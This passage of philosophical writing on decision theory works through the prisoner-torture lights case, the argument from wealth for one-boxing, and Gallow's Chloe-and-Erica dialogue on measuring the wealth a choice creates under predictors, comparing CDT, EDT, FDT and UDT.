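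Suppose 1,000 prisoners face this, 500 of whom will suffer torture. If none of them pay, they see 1,000 red lights, of which 900 come before torture. If they all pay, they see 1,090, of which 945 come before torture. So a prisoner who sees red should be 90% sure of torture if he doesn't pay and about 87% sure if he does. An evidential decision theorist who counts this way pays for the better news, but the captors still torture 500 people. The extra red lights only make each one a weaker sign of torture. (Some theories of self-locating belief would count differently, but Isaacs and Levinstein give a variant, with bright and dim lamps, in which the main theories all agree that paying is better news.)

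Ahmed and Price argued for EDT on the ground that everyone can see in advance that one-boxing has the better average return. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the same is true of refusing to pay the captors. As with the absent-minded driver, an average per person and an average per observation can favour different acts. If we average per person from the start, the argument from wealth favours both one-boxing and refusing to pay. FDT and UDT recommend both acts, whereas EDT recommends only one-boxing and CDT only refusing to pay.

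Gallow's character Chloe tries to find a comparison that favours CDT. The predictor in their game is right 90% of the time, so Erica averages $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe first suggests comparing them over a series of games in which both find the million equally often, which would always put her $1,000 ahead. Erica objects with another game, in which a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors she expects the player not to choose. Someone who always picks the black door averages $20, but the white door would have averaged $80 over the same games. The reverse holds for someone who always picks white, so both choices would fail Chloe's test. The test also compares a player whose choices the predictor can anticipate with one whose choices she can't, because the money has to stay where it is when the imaginary player picks the other door.

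Chloe finally proposes to count only the wealth that people create by their choices. A rich heir, she points out, need not be a wise investor. If B is the alternative to act A, K is a way things might be that the agent can't affect, and V is the money she would get, then act A earns

Σ P(K | A) × [V(A, K) − V(B, K)],

where the sum runs over every K. Two-boxing earns $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000, however much each person takes home. Each door loses $60, so Chloe may choose either.

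This explains how someone can be poor without having chosen badly, but it has a drawback. In Gallow's last game, envelope Y contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time. People who take X get $10 on average but would have got $20 from Y, so they lose $10 by Chloe's measure. People who take Y get $20 but would have got $90 on average from X, so they lose $70. Chloe therefore takes X and ends up with half as much as Erica on average. If she could have committed to a choice before the prediction, she would have chosen Y.
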